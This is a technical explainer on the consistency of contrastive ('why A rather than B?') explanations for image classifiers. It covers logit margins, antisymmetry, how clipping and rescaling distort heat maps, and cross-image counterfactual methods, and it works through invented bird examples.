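# Consistency of contrastive explanations for pairwise class decisions in image classifiers

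## What does it mean for two opposite class comparisons to agree?

A contrastive explanation of an image classifier's decision answers the question "why class A rather than class B?", usually with a heat map laid over the photograph or a few outlined regions. People who ask this usually have a particular confusion in mind. *SCOUT* (Wang and Vasconcelos, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who sees the prediction "lesion A" and wants to know why it isn't lesion B. One can also swap the classes and ask "why B rather than A?". It seems reasonable to want the two answers to agree, but what agreement means when both questions concern the same photograph is nearly the opposite of what it means when each concerns a different photograph.

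Wang and Vasconcelos illustrate their method with two red songbirds, the cardinal and the summer tanager. The male cardinal has a crest, a black mask and a thick orange-red bill. The male summer tanager is red almost all over and has a paler bill, with no crest or mask. Suppose a classifier receives a photograph of a male cardinal and outputs "cardinal", and somebody asks why it did not output "summer tanager". The class to explain, cardinal, is the *fact*, and the class to compare it with, summer tanager, is the *foil*.

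### Logits, margins and maps

A neural network that classifies images computes one raw score per class, called a logit. A final step, softmax, turns the logits into probabilities: it raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. For two classes $a$ and $b$ with logits $z_a$ and $z_b$, the total cancels from the ratio of their probabilities:

$$\frac{p_a}{p_b} = e^{z_a - z_b}$$

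As Piland, Sweet and Czajka point out in *DiffGradCAM* (2025), softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and with two classes softmax reduces to a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1) of the single difference. Adding ten to every logit would therefore leave the probabilities unchanged. The difference between the two classes' logits is the natural target for a contrastive explanation. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) calls it the logit margin, $M_{a,b}(x) = z_a(x) - z_b(x)$ for an image $x$. The margin is positive when class $a$ has a higher logit than class $b$.

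An attribution map divides an output of the network among the locations in the image, giving each a number for its contribution. Wang and Vasconcelos use a common method, which starts from a layer where the network represents the image as a coarse grid of cells, each holding a list of activations. At every cell, they multiply the activations by the gradient of the class's output with respect to those activations and add up the products. A cell scores high if it contains a feature and more of that feature would raise the output. They apply this method to softmax probabilities and combine several maps, so their final maps are not simply maps of the margin, though they address the same question.

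An example with invented numbers shows how the margin affects a map. Suppose both logits are sums of contributions from the same three regions of the cardinal photograph.

| Region | Contribution to cardinal logit | Contribution to tanager logit | Contribution to margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red breast | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Black mask | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| Wing | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Whole image | 9 | 7 | +2 |

A margin of 2 makes "cardinal" about 7.4 times as probable as "summer tanager". A map of the cardinal logit alone would be brightest on the breast, which does not help distinguish the two birds, while a map of the margin would highlight the mask and not the breast.

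### Why the foil changes the answer

Philosophers studied contrastive questions before anyone applied them to neural networks. *Contrastive explanation* (Miller, 2021) builds on the *difference condition*, a rule Peter Lipton proposed in 1990. To explain why the fact occurred rather than the foil, one must cite a cause of the fact and the absence of a corresponding event in the history of the foil's not occurring. In Miller's example, a system labels a picture "crow". It could answer "why crow?" by citing the beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour. The beak and feet don't help answer "why crow rather than magpie?", because magpies have them too, but the absence of a magpie's white plumage does.

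Temple argued in 1988, as Miller recounts, that "why P rather than Q?" is just the ordinary question "why P and not Q?" and not a separate kind of question. Lipton replied that answering the ordinary question takes much more, because it requires knowing the causes of both P and not-Q, whereas people can answer "rather than" questions well without knowing most of those causes.

Miller illustrates this with a toy classifier that sorts insects and spiders by five features. Bees and flies both have six legs, five eyes and compound eyes, but bees have a stinger and four wings, while flies have no stinger and two wings. Someone who knows only the number of wings can't explain why the output was "bee", but can explain why it was "bee" rather than "fly". Having six legs is a cause of the output, because the classifier would not have returned "bee" with any other number, but it isn't part of the contrastive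 answer because flies also have six legs.

In a trained network, shared evidence rarely drops out so cleanly and often cancels only in part. Visser and colleagues compared beagles with English foxhounds, two breeds that their network often confuses, using visual patterns ("concepts") extracted from its internal activations. Several concepts strongly raised the beagle logit but also raised the foxhound logit, so subtracting one logit from the other removed much of their effect. One concept that ranked high for "beagle" in general mattered much less in the comparison. Another concept found in the analysis of beagles had a strongly negative score, which means it favoured "foxhound".

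Contrastive explanations are useful mainly for classes that look alike, because a dissimilar foil barely changes the answer. In *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020) show a spoonbill for which the "why spoonbill?" map covers the body, while the "rather than flamingo?" map highlights the neck, where the two birds differ. They also computed maps for all 999 foils for a photograph that a 1,000-class network had labelled "bullmastiff". Most foils gave the dog's face, which the ordinary map had already highlighted. When the foil was the boxer, a similar breed, the map picked out the snout. These are illustrations on single photographs, not measurements, but they fit the arithmetic. A golf ball shares almost no evidence with a dog, so subtracting the golf ball logit from the bullmastiff logit removes almost nothing.

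### One photograph, both questions

If we reverse the question for the same cardinal photograph, every entry in the last column of the table changes sign, because the margin of tanager over cardinal is the negative of the margin of cardinal over tanager. The mask goes from +3 to −3, and the wing from −1 to +1. Evidence for cardinal over tanager therefore counts equally against tanager over cardinal. If a method's maps change sign in this way when the two classes are swapped, the property is called antisymmetry.

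The regions that support the two classes should therefore differ. If one explanation highlights the mask as the reason for "cardinal rather than tanager" and the other highlights the same mask as the reason for "tanager rather than cardinal", the mask would have to both raise and lower the margin between the two classes. A large region can contain cues for both classes, but its net contribution to the margin has only one sign.

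Taken strictly, the reversed question, "why tanager rather than cardinal?", has no answer. Miller's definition requires the fact to be true and the foil false, and the classifier did not call this bird a tanager. The reversed question makes sense only as a question about evidence, namely which parts of this photograph count towards tanager and against cardinal. The network computes both logits for every image, so that question has an answer, even when the answer is "hardly any".

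### A photograph of each class

The reversed question is no longer odd if we ask it about a photograph of an actual summer tanager that the classifier labels correctly. Miller calls a question *counterfactual* when it compares an actual outcome with a hypothetical one in the same situation, and *bi-factual* when it compares two actual outcomes from two situations. Some clinicians in a study he cites wanted the second kind of comparison. They asked to see past patients who had presented similarly, whether or not the diagnosis had been the same.

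Wang and Vasconcelos build their explanations on this pattern. They compute one map on the cardinal photograph for "cardinal, not tanager" and a second on a tanager photograph for "tanager, not cardinal", then show the viewer both. The first map should mark features that occur only in cardinals, and the second should mark features that occur only in tanagers, but they also want the two marked regions to match.

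Both demands can hold because a part, such as the bill, is distinct from its attributes, such as colour. In one of their examples, a Laysan albatross has a white throat and yellow bill, while a sooty albatross has a black throat and bill. A good pair of maps marks the throat and bill on both photographs, even though the colours differ. Miller's insect example works the same way. Under his definition, the answer to "why fly rather than bee?" cites the same parts as the answer to the opposite question, the stinger and the wings, with their values exchanged. Difference is symmetric, so a cardinal's bill differs from a tanager's as much as the tanager's differs from the cardinal's.

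So heavy overlap between the two highlighted regions is a fault when both comparisons are made on one photograph, but a merit when they are made on two. The first judgment is firmer because it follows from the change of sign when the comparison is reversed. The second assumes that the classes have the same parts and that the classifier separates them by comparing corresponding parts.

The assumption that opposite explanations should overlap can fail. Kaidashova, Finzel and Schmid (2025), in *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification*, work with teapots and vases. Mentioning the spout may be enough to explain "teapot rather than vase", but a vase has no spout to highlight when explaining the reverse. Wang and Vasconcelos also tested their method on ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which objects serve as parts. They treat an object as a correct answer if it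 occurs in one class of scene and never in the other. The correct answers for the two directions therefore have no object in common, so a perfect pair of explanations would not overlap.

### Both standards are in use

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) sorts the ways of evaluating explanations proposed in 362 publications into 41 groups. One group, "output contrastivity", covers tests of whether explanations for different classes on the same input differ. The map for "car" should highlight different regions from the map for "dog", and less similar explanations score better. Five publications propose versions of this test. Some compare the most likely class with the least likely, one compares the top prediction with a class picked at random, and one uses the two classes of a binary task.

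Two details limit what a low score on this metric can show. Dembinsky and colleagues list it under plausibility, meaning agreement with human expectations, and not under fidelity, which concerns the model's actual reasoning. Their description also has the metric compare explanations for single classes, "why car?" against "why dog?", without requiring that either be contrastive. This hardly matters for cars and dogs, but it does for the two red birds. In the invented table, the breast is the largest contributor to both logits, so two accurate single-class maps would both be brightest there. Wang and Vasconcelos observe that ordinary attribution maps usually cover much of the object, which makes them overlap when the classes are similar. Overlap between the "why cardinal?" and "why tanager?" maps is therefore weak evidence of a fault, while overlap between the two "rather than" maps is strong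 evidence of one.

Wang and Vasconcelos use part IoU to score what they call the semantic consistency of the two regions in paired photographs. Part IoU is the number of parts found in both regions divided by the number found in either, and higher is better. A researcher who applied the low-overlap standard to their albatross photographs would mark the method down for finding the bill in both. "Consistency" also has a third meaning, tested by Kaidashova and colleagues, which is that explanations stay stable when someone adds noise to an image or rotates it.

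### The usual test bed: CUB-200

Checking whether two regions show the same part requires a record of where the parts are. Researchers mostly use the 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species that Wah, Branson and colleagues describe in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (CUB-200). Birds suit this purpose because all the species have the same basic parts, but some pairs, including many sparrows, are nearly indistinguishable even to expert bird watchers.

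Five crowd workers marked 15 parts in each photograph, or noted that a part was out of sight. The parts were the back, beak, belly, breast, crown, forehead, nape, tail, throat, and the left and right eye, leg and wing. The median of the workers' clicks became each part's location. Workers also answered questions about 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options. Most of the attributes describe the colour, pattern or shape of a particular part. A researcher can use these records to check whether two highlighted regions contain the same part, and separately whether that part looks different in the two species.

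The records limit such checks in several ways. Each part is marked by a single point, so a region can cover half a wing and still miss that point. Left and right are separate parts, so two birds facing opposite ways can show the same feature under different labels unless the researcher merges them. Branches, water and sky have no labels, although a classifier may well use them. Wah and colleagues caution that part and attribute annotations are more open to error and subjective judgement than species names. Caltech warns on the dataset's page that some of the photographs also occur in ImageNet, on which many networks are first trained, so a network may already have been trained on some of its test images.

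## On one image, does reversing the question only flip the sign?

Reversing the question flips only the sign of a logit-margin map, provided the method treats the margin as one logit minus the other throughout. Several published methods for "why A rather than B?" compute something slightly different, so their two maps are not exact opposites. Others compute exact opposites but drop the sign when drawing the heat map. A researcher who finds that the two maps are not opposites should check for both causes before attributing the mismatch to the classifier.

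### Three properties and a theorem

*Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful treatment of the algebra, although it comes from outside computer vision. It studies networks of statements that support or attack one another, where each statement ends up with a numerical strength. In an animal classifier, for example, "it has stripes" and "it is a zebra" would both be statements.

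Suppose an ordinary attribution method gives a feature $r$ the number $\phi_a(r)$ for its contribution to class $a$. A contrastive attribution $\Phi_{a,b}(r)$ gives the same feature a number for its contribution to the lead of $a$ over $b$. Yin and colleagues list properties that such a number should have, including these:

- **Antisymmetry:** $\Phi_{a,b}(r) = -\Phi_{b,a}(r)$. This is the change of sign seen earlier on the cardinal photograph.
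- **Calibration:** if $\phi_b(r) = 0$, then $\Phi_{a,b}(r) = \phi_a(r)$. A feature that does nothing for the foil keeps its ordinary score.
- **Additivity:** $\Phi_{a,b}(r) = \Phi_{a,c}(r) + \Phi_{c,b}(r)$. Comparing $a$ with $b$ directly gives the same result as going through a third class $c$.

Comparing a class with itself is a quick test of antisymmetry. The result must be zero everywhere, because zero is the only number that equals its own negative.

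Subtracting one single-class attribution from the other satisfies all three properties. Yin and colleagues also prove the converse: if a contrastive attribution depends only on the two numbers $\phi_a(r)$ and $\phi_b(r)$, then subtraction is the only rule with all three. Their proof adds a new statement $n$ that has no connection to anything else. They assume that adding it leaves the existing attributions alone and that nothing contributes to it, so $\phi_n(r) = 0$. Then they route the comparison through $n$:

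$$\Phi_{a,b}(r) = \Phi_{a,n}(r) + \Phi_{n,b}(r) = \phi_a(r) - \phi_b(r)$$

The first step is additivity. Calibration turns $\Phi_{a,n}(r)$ into $\phi_a(r)$, and calibration together with antisymmetry turns $\Phi_{n,b}(r)$ into $-\phi_b(r)$.

Antisymmetry is a much weaker requirement than additivity. The rule $(\phi_a - \phi_b)(1 + \phi_a^2\phi_b^2)$ is antisymmetric and calibrated, yet for contributions of 3 and 2 it gives 37, where subtraction gives 1. Only additivity excludes this rule. A method can therefore pass the reversal test for every pair of classes and still give maps that violate additivity across three. Additivity, however, implies antisymmetry if the classes are allowed to coincide. Setting all three classes to $a$ shows that the comparison of $a$ with itself is zero, so the comparisons of $a$ with $b$ and $b$ with $a$ must sum to zero.

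Additivity also reduces computation. A classifier of 200 bird species has 19,900 pairs to compare, but Yin and colleagues' algorithm would need to compute only the 199 comparisons between neighbours in a list of the species, and would get the rest by adding those together.

### From statements to image regions

The theorem's argument also works for image classifiers, though the theorem itself doesn't apply directly because a classifier has no statements that attack each other. An extra class whose logit is the same for every image takes the place of the isolated statement. No image region contributes to that logit, so the map for "A rather than the constant class" should be A's ordinary map. If the maps also have to be additive, the map for "A rather than B" must be A's map minus B's.

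If an attribution method is linear in the output it explains, its map of the margin $z_a - z_b$ equals its map of $z_a$ minus its map of $z_b$. The map is then antisymmetric, meaning that swapping the two classes only flips its sign. Gradients are linear because the derivative of a difference is the difference of the derivatives. Measuring how far an output falls when a region is removed is also linear, and so are Shapley values, which average such changes over many combinations of regions. Integrated gradients, a method that accumulates gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one, is linear as long as the baseline and path stay the same.

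Yin and colleagues tried the gradient version on a small neural network that sorts defendants into low, medium and high risk of reoffending. They had altered the training labels to give the network a racial bias. For one African-American defendant whom the network rated "medium", race contributed −0.0175 to the "medium" score, the smallest of the eight inputs' contributions. Its contribution to "medium rather than low" was 0.2764, the largest of the eight. By subtraction, race must have contributed about −0.294 to the score for the foil, "low". An explanation of "medium" alone would therefore leave out nearly all of the contrast.

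An attribution can change sign perfectly and still be wrong. In a four-statement example by Yin and colleagues, removing one statement widens the gap between two others from 11/32 to 12/32. The gradient and Shapley methods both give that statement a score of +1/8, which suggests that removing it should narrow the gap. Reversing the question changes the score to −1/8, which is equally misleading about the effect of removal.

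### Half the evidence on each map

This example uses two invented bird species, A and B, and one photograph in which the wing, throat and crest contribute to both logits. Many heat maps replace negative values with zero before display, an operation called ReLU. The last two columns show its effect.

| Region | To logit A | To logit B | A rather than B | B rather than A | A rather than B, clipped | B rather than A, clipped |
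|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Throat | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Crest | 3 | 0 | 3 | −3 | 3 | 0 |

Each clipped map shows only the evidence for one class, so the first shows that the crest favours A but not that the throat favours B. Subtracting the second map from the first restores the signed map, provided both use the same scale. Plotting software often stretches each map to the full range of colours, which makes the throat's 2 look as bright as the crest's 3.

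The negative areas that clipping discards can be large. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, removed the clipping step from Grad-CAM, a widely used method that sums a network's feature maps, weighted by their average gradients. In every photograph they displayed, the negative areas of the ordinary single-class map were much larger than the positive ones, although the study they were repeating had claimed the opposite. Eriksson and colleagues suspect that the two groups drew their maps differently, so the apparent balance of positive and negative evidence may depend on how the maps are plotted.

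Clipping also settles the result of any overlap test in advance. No location can be positive in both a map and its negative, so the clipped maps of an antisymmetric method never overlap, whatever the classifier has learned. Some researchers plot absolute values instead, and then the two maps are identical. The same attributions would get the best possible score on a test that rewards low overlap in one case and the worst possible score in the other. (A little overlap can return if software clips a coarse grid first and enlarges it afterwards, because interpolation spreads bright cells into their neighbours.)

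The obvious remedy is to keep the negative values. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026) does this with BiCAM, a method for vision transformers. These networks cut an image into patches, gather information from them into a summary vector, and use that vector to classify the image. For each patch, BiCAM multiplies the summary vector's attention weight on the patch by the effect the patch's content would have on the chosen class's logit. It adds these products over the last two-thirds of the network's layers without clipping them. In one photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the map for "tusker" colours the elephant red for support and the zebra blue for opposition, and the map for "zebra" swaps the colours.

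BiCAM explains one logit at a time, so it doesn't guarantee antisymmetry, even though the maps look antisymmetric for the elephant and the zebra, which are separate objects in separate places. In the bird example, the single-class contributions are (3, 0, 3) and (3, 2, 0), so there is nothing negative to display and the wing would be red for both species. Su and Luo's measurements also suggest that blue regions usually match the other objects less closely than they do in the elephant photograph. They compared the blue regions with the outlines of the other objects in each scene, dividing the shared area by the combined area. The average was 0.26 on VOC 2012 and 0.11 on COCO, two collections of everyday scenes, while the red regions scored 0.37 and 0.30 against the objects being explained. A small change, applying BiCAM to the margin instead of a single logit, would make it antisymmetric.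 The attention and patch contents don't depend on the class, so the method is linear in the output, and reversing the margin would produce the exact opposite map.

Rescaling a signed map can move its zero point. For their test on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Su and Luo rescaled each map so that its lowest value became 0 and its highest 1, then kept everything above 0.5. Rescaling the bird example this way turns (0, −2, 3) into (0.4, 0, 1), and the reversed map, (0, 2, −3), into (0.6, 1, 0). The wing contributes nothing in either direction, but it is dropped for "A rather than B" and kept for "B rather than A". A colour scale centred on zero, which Eriksson and colleagues used, avoids this.

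### When each question has its own concepts

A method can apply a linear attribution to the margin and still fail to reverse if it changes what it attributes the margin *to*. Visser and colleagues divide the margin among visual concepts instead of image locations, and call the result contrastive concept importance. They take the activations just before the network's final layer and factorise them into ten recurring patterns for a given class. They then approximate each image's activations as a sum of these patterns with non-negative coefficients $u_1, \dots, u_{10}$. Feeding that approximation to the final layer gives an approximate margin $\hat{M}_{a,b}(u)$, which they explain with integrated gradients, starting from a baseline where every coefficient is zero:

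$$\text{CCI}_i = u_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \hat{M}_{a,b}(\alpha u)}{\partial u_i}\, d\alpha$$

When only a linear layer remains, the gradient is constant along the path, so the integral reduces to a multiplication. For example, if a pattern has a coefficient of 2, and each unit of it adds 1.5 to the beagle logit and 1 to the foxhound logit, its score for "beagle rather than foxhound" is 2 × (1.5 − 1) = 1.

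With a fixed set of patterns, exchanging the classes flips the sign of every score. Visser and colleagues also split each score into its effect through the fact's logit and its effect through the foil's. Reversing the question exchanges these two components and changes their signs. In the bird example, both the wing and an irrelevant branch would score zero, but the wing's score combines +3 through the fact's logit with −3 through the foil's, while the branch has no effect through either. Shared evidence like the wing made the beagle's contrast with the English foxhound less clear. It mattered less against the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with the beagle less often. In that comparison, more concepts raised the beagle logit while barely affecting the ridgeback logit or even lowering it.

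In their experiments, though, the patterns come from the class being explained, so reversing the beagle question in the same way would mean extracting a new set of patterns from foxhounds. The foxhounds' second concept is a different pattern from the beagles' second concept, so their scores couldn't be compared. The totals needn't be opposites either. Suppose the final layer receives two activations, 4 and 2, and the margin of A over B is the first minus the second, so the true margin is 2 in favour of A. If A's only pattern covers the first activation and B's only pattern covers the second, then A's explanation describes a lead of 4 for A and B's describes a lead of 2 for B, so each explanation favours its own class.

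Ten patterns capture more of the activations than one does, so the real discrepancy should be smaller than in this example. Visser and colleagues warn that their approximation loses information and that readers should hesitate to rely on the size of the scores. The definition works with any set of patterns, so a researcher can restore antisymmetry by using the same set for both questions. A single dictionary of concepts for all classes would do this for every pair, but Visser and colleagues leave that to future work.

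### When other classes enter the comparison

Many methods start from the softmax probabilities instead of the logits, which brings every other class into the explanation. In *Why Not Other Classes?*, Wang and Wang recommend this. Their "weighted contrast" subtracts a weighted average of all the other classes' maps from the map of one class, giving more weight to classes with higher probabilities. They prove that for gradient methods this is equivalent to explaining the class's softmax probability, apart from a scale factor.

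The derivative of $p_a$ is $p_a(1 - p_a)$ with respect to its own logit and $-p_a p_s$ with respect to the logit of any other class $s$. If classes A, B and C have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the gradients with respect to the three logits are:

$$\nabla p_A = (0.24,\ -0.18,\ -0.06) \qquad \nabla p_B = (-0.18,\ 0.21,\ -0.03)$$

These are not opposites, because they add up to (0.06, 0.03, −0.09) instead of zero. The sum is the gradient of $p_C$ with its sign changed. The three probabilities always total 1, so any change that lowers C's probability must raise the combined probability of A and B by the same amount.

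This affects the wing of the invented bird. Suppose class C gets no contribution from the wing, throat or crest, and that constant terms in the logits account for the probabilities above. The wing then scores 0.24 × 3 − 0.18 × 3 = +0.18 on the map for A and −0.18 × 3 + 0.21 × 3 = +0.09 on the map for B. It doesn't help separate A from B, but it separates both from C, so both maps highlight it. Both maps are correct, but one shows why the classifier would choose A rather than any other class and the other shows why it would choose B rather than any other class, and those two questions aren't reversals of each other.

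The discrepancy shrinks as the remaining classes become less probable. If C's probability falls to zero while A stays twice as probable as B, the gradients become (0.22, −0.22, 0) and (−0.22, 0.22, 0), and the maps are exact opposites. One of Wang and Wang's photographs, of a black-footed albatross, is close to this case. The network gave albatross a probability of 0.221 and northern fulmar 0.731, leaving 0.048 for everything else. The formula gives logit weights of about 0.197 for fulmar and −0.162 for albatross when one asks about the fulmar, and −0.162 for fulmar and 0.172 for albatross when one asks about the albatross.

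Wang and Wang say that their maps for the two most probable classes look complementary only because those classes dominate. Eriksson and colleagues saw the same near-complementary pattern in randomly chosen CUB-200 photographs where the second class had a probability above 0.1. Neither group measured how close the maps came to being opposites, so the pattern is a visual impression, but it agrees with the arithmetic.

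Both groups also tried "max contrast", which subtracts only the map of the strongest rival. For the two most probable classes this gives exact inverses, because each is the other's strongest rival. This doesn't hold for every pair, since the third-place class is compared with the leader, but the leader is compared with the runner-up. Wang and Wang reject max contrast because it ignores every class except the strongest rival. In one photograph the bird's head supported both groove-billed ani, the network's top prediction, and shiny cowbird, its third. The weighted map showed that the head supported the cowbird more, but the max-contrast map did not.

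There is good reason to include other classes when explaining a prediction as a whole, but a question about two named classes is better answered without them. One way to exclude them is to apply softmax to just the two logits, as Wang and Wang do when they score their maps. The gradients of the two probabilities are then exact opposites.

Prabhushankar and colleagues bring in the other classes by a different route. When a network trains on an image, a loss function measures how far its output is from the correct class. They put the foil where the correct class would go and pass the gradient of that loss back through Grad-CAM. For recognition they use the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\log p_B$ when B is the foil. Its gradient with respect to the logits is $p - e_B$, where $p$ is the list of probabilities and $e_B$ has a 1 for class B and 0 elsewhere. With the same three probabilities:

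| Question | Formula | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rather than B | $p - e_B$ | 0.6 | −0.7 | 0.1 |
| B rather than A | $p - e_A$ | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The two rows add up to (0.2, −0.4, 0.2) instead of zero. The formula contains the foil but not the fact, which affects the map only through the network's output probabilities. "Why A rather than B?" and "why C rather than B?" therefore have the same map.

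The method also fails the test of comparing a class with itself. The formula for "A rather than A" is $p - e_A$, which is not zero and is identical to the formula for "B rather than A". Prabhushankar and colleagues show such a map for their photograph of a bullmastiff and a cat. The map highlights the cat, which they interpret as the part of the image that keeps the network from being fully confident in "bullmastiff". This seems reasonable, but it makes the map an answer to "why not A with certainty?", which involves no particular foil.

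The two directions differ more when the network is confident. At probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the weights for "A rather than B" are (0.98, −0.99, 0.01), almost exactly those of the margin, (1, −1, 0). The weights for "B rather than A" are (−0.02, 0.01, 0.01). If software scales both maps to full brightness, the second looks as vivid as the first, although its values are tiny. Subtracting the second map from the first before scaling avoids this problem, because $(p - e_B) - (p - e_A) = e_A - e_B$, which is the gradient of the margin.

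Later work continued to use the loss-based method. In *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks*, AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2022) present it as the contrastive type of explanation, alongside types that answer "why P?" and "what if not P?". In *VOICE*, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024) compute a map for every foil whose probability exceeds a threshold, then use the variance across the maps at each pixel to estimate the uncertainty of an explanation. The lack of antisymmetry does no harm there because every map contains the same contribution from $p$, which does not change the variance unless the maps are clipped or rescaled individually first.

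### When the subtraction is only partial

*Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) subtracts class B's score from class A's, but usually only part of it. It explains $z_A - \gamma z_B$, where $\gamma$ is an adjustable "comparison strength". It computes a weight for each feature map from this difference, adds up the weighted maps, and then clips negative values. With Grad-CAM at the last layer before a linear classifier, these weights are proportional to the classifier's weights for the two classes, so the comparison requires no photograph of class B.

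At $\gamma = 1$ the unclipped map is the margin map. Zhang and colleagues use 0.6 by default. Some rearranging shows what that does:

$$z_A - \gamma z_B = \frac{1+\gamma}{2}\,(z_A - z_B) + \frac{1-\gamma}{2}\,(z_A + z_B)$$

At 0.6, the map is 0.8 times the margin map plus 0.2 times the map of the sum of the two logits. Swapping the classes flips the sign of the margin part but doesn't change the sum part. The wing contributes 6 to the sum of the logits, so it scores 1.2 in both directions and clipping doesn't remove it.

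The default strength is a deliberate compromise. At $\gamma = 0$ the method reduces to ordinary Grad-CAM and highlights most of the bird, while higher values concentrate the map on details. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.6 after looking at masking tests, although one of their scores peaked at 0.8. The drawback is that the map can change when the decision doesn't. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the prediction untouched but changes single-class explanations, which is why Wang and Wang object to them. If the wing contributed 5 more to every logit, its score would rise by 5 on a single-class map, by 2 on a Finer-CAM map at the default strength, and not at all on a margin map.

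The default version also averages the comparisons with the three most similar classes, so there is no single question to reverse. The summer tanager might be among the three classes closest to the cardinal even if the cardinal is not among the three closest to the tanager.

Zhang and colleagues extend the idea to Score-CAM, which masks the image with each feature map and weights the map by the resulting logit minus the logit for a blank image. Their formula for the comparison subtracts the blank image's logit for the fact but not for the foil. As printed, the formula therefore isn't antisymmetric even at $\gamma = 1$, unless the blank image's two logits sum to zero. Subtracting the blank image's whole margin would fix this.

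Subtracting one class's ordinary clipped heat map from the other's always gives an antisymmetric result, but Zhang and colleagues show an example in which that result is noisy, while Finer-CAM gives a clean background. Clipping first can also erase real evidence. If a region contributes −1 to A and −4 to B, it favours A by 3, but both clipped maps are zero there, and so is their difference. Yin and colleagues' theorem does not rule out this procedure, which still subtracts one base attribution from another, with the clipped maps as the base attributions.

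### Separating the formula from the display

Adding the raw maps for both directions, before any clipping, rescaling or enlarging, distinguishes the two kinds of mismatch. If the sum is zero everywhere, any mismatch in the finished pictures comes from the display. Otherwise it comes from the formula, and the remainder helps identify the extra ingredient. The table applies this check to the invented bird, with the same probabilities as before and no contribution from any region to class C. Each entry lists the values for the wing, throat and crest, in that order.

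| Quantity explained | A rather than B | B rather than A | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | (0, −2, 3) | (0, 2, −3) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Softmax probability | (0.18, −0.36, 0.72) | (0.09, 0.42, −0.54) | (0.27, 0.06, 0.18) |
| Loss with the foil as target | (−0.3, −1.4, 1.8) | (−0.3, 0.6, −1.2) | (−0.6, −0.8, 0.6) |
| Finer-CAM, strength 0.6, unclipped | (1.2, −1.2, 3) | (1.2, 2, −1.8) | (2.4, 0.8, 1.2) |

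The finished heat maps don't reliably reflect these sums. After clipping, the softmax and Finer-CAM maps both highlight the wing in each direction, so the mismatch remains visible. The loss gradient is just as far from antisymmetric, but its wing score is negative in both directions, so clipping removes it. This leaves only the crest in one map and only the throat in the other, the same regions that the margin maps highlight. A researcher who compared only the clipped maps would wrongly conclude that the loss-gradient method reverses correctly.

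Rescaling can also suggest a contrast that the raw values lack. Eriksson and colleagues adapted FullGrad, another gradient method, by removing a step that takes absolute values, and the resulting maps were negative everywhere. After they normalised the maps, positive and negative regions appeared that resembled those of the other methods. However, the colours depended on the normalisation and no longer marked which regions raised or lowered the score.

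Some methods clip during the calculation, so changing the display can't undo it. Prabhushankar and AlRegib's approach can be used with Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative signals at many steps as it works back through the network. A signal and its negative lose different parts, so even the exact margin gives two maps that aren't opposites. Their approach also works with SmoothGrad, which averages maps over copies of the image with random noise added. SmoothGrad is linear, but its two maps will differ slightly in more than sign unless the researcher uses the same noise for both questions.

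Methods such as SCOUT, which multiply maps instead of subtracting one from the other, aren't designed to produce a change of sign. With any method, an explanation's failure to reverse on a single image isn't evidence that the classifier is inconsistent, because the margin itself always reverses exactly.

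## How are explanations paired across an image of each class?

The margin reverses exactly only within a single photograph. No equation links the explanations for two different photographs, so a method could mark the bill on the first bird and the tail on the second without any algebraic error. If the marked regions do correspond, either the classifier relies on the same parts in both birds or the method forces the regions to match.

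Published methods all start from a query image, the photograph to explain, and a counter image, a photograph of the foil class. They differ in how much they force the explanations for the two images to correspond.

### Exchanging cells until the prediction changes

In 2019 Yash Goyal and colleagues proposed what they called counterfactual visual explanations. Their method transplants pieces of the counter image into the query image until the prediction changes to the foil. The transplant happens inside the network, on the grid of cells, so nobody has to paint a realistic bird that is half cardinal and half tanager. Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, build on this method and describe its steps:

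1. Cut the network in two. The first part, $f$, turns an image into a grid of cells, and the second part, $g$, turns the grid into class probabilities.
2. Run $f$ once on each image.
3. Overwrite one query cell with one counter cell, run $g$ and record the foil's probability. Repeat this for every combination of a query cell and a counter cell.
4. Keep the replacement that gives the foil the highest probability.
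5. If the prediction has not yet changed to the foil, go back to step 3 with the edited grid.

For a query image $I$ and a counter image $I'$, the edited grid is

$$f(I^*) = (1 - \mathbf{a}) \circ f(I) + \mathbf{a} \circ P f(I')$$

Here $P$ rearranges the counter cells, $\mathbf{a}$ is a list of zeros and ones that marks which query cells to overwrite, and $\circ$ multiplies cell by cell. The viewer sees the overwritten cells outlined on one photograph and their replacements outlined on the other.

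Step 3 takes a lot of computation. In the experiments by Vandenhende and colleagues, each photograph becomes a grid of 7 × 7 cells, so every edit requires 49² = 2,401 runs of $g$. With VGG-16, an older network that is still common in research on explanations, the search needed 5.5 edits on average, or about 13,000 runs per explanation. A 14 × 14 grid would require 16 times as many runs per edit.

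Even this search is a shortcut. It chooses edits one at a time and keeps each one, so it may miss a smaller set of cells that would also change the prediction. Trying every replacement of two cells at once would take about 2.8 million runs, compared with 4,802 for two greedy edits. Wang and Vasconcelos describe the search time as exponential in the size of the region. That fits a search over whole sets of cells, but the greedy version's running time grows only in proportion to the number of edits.

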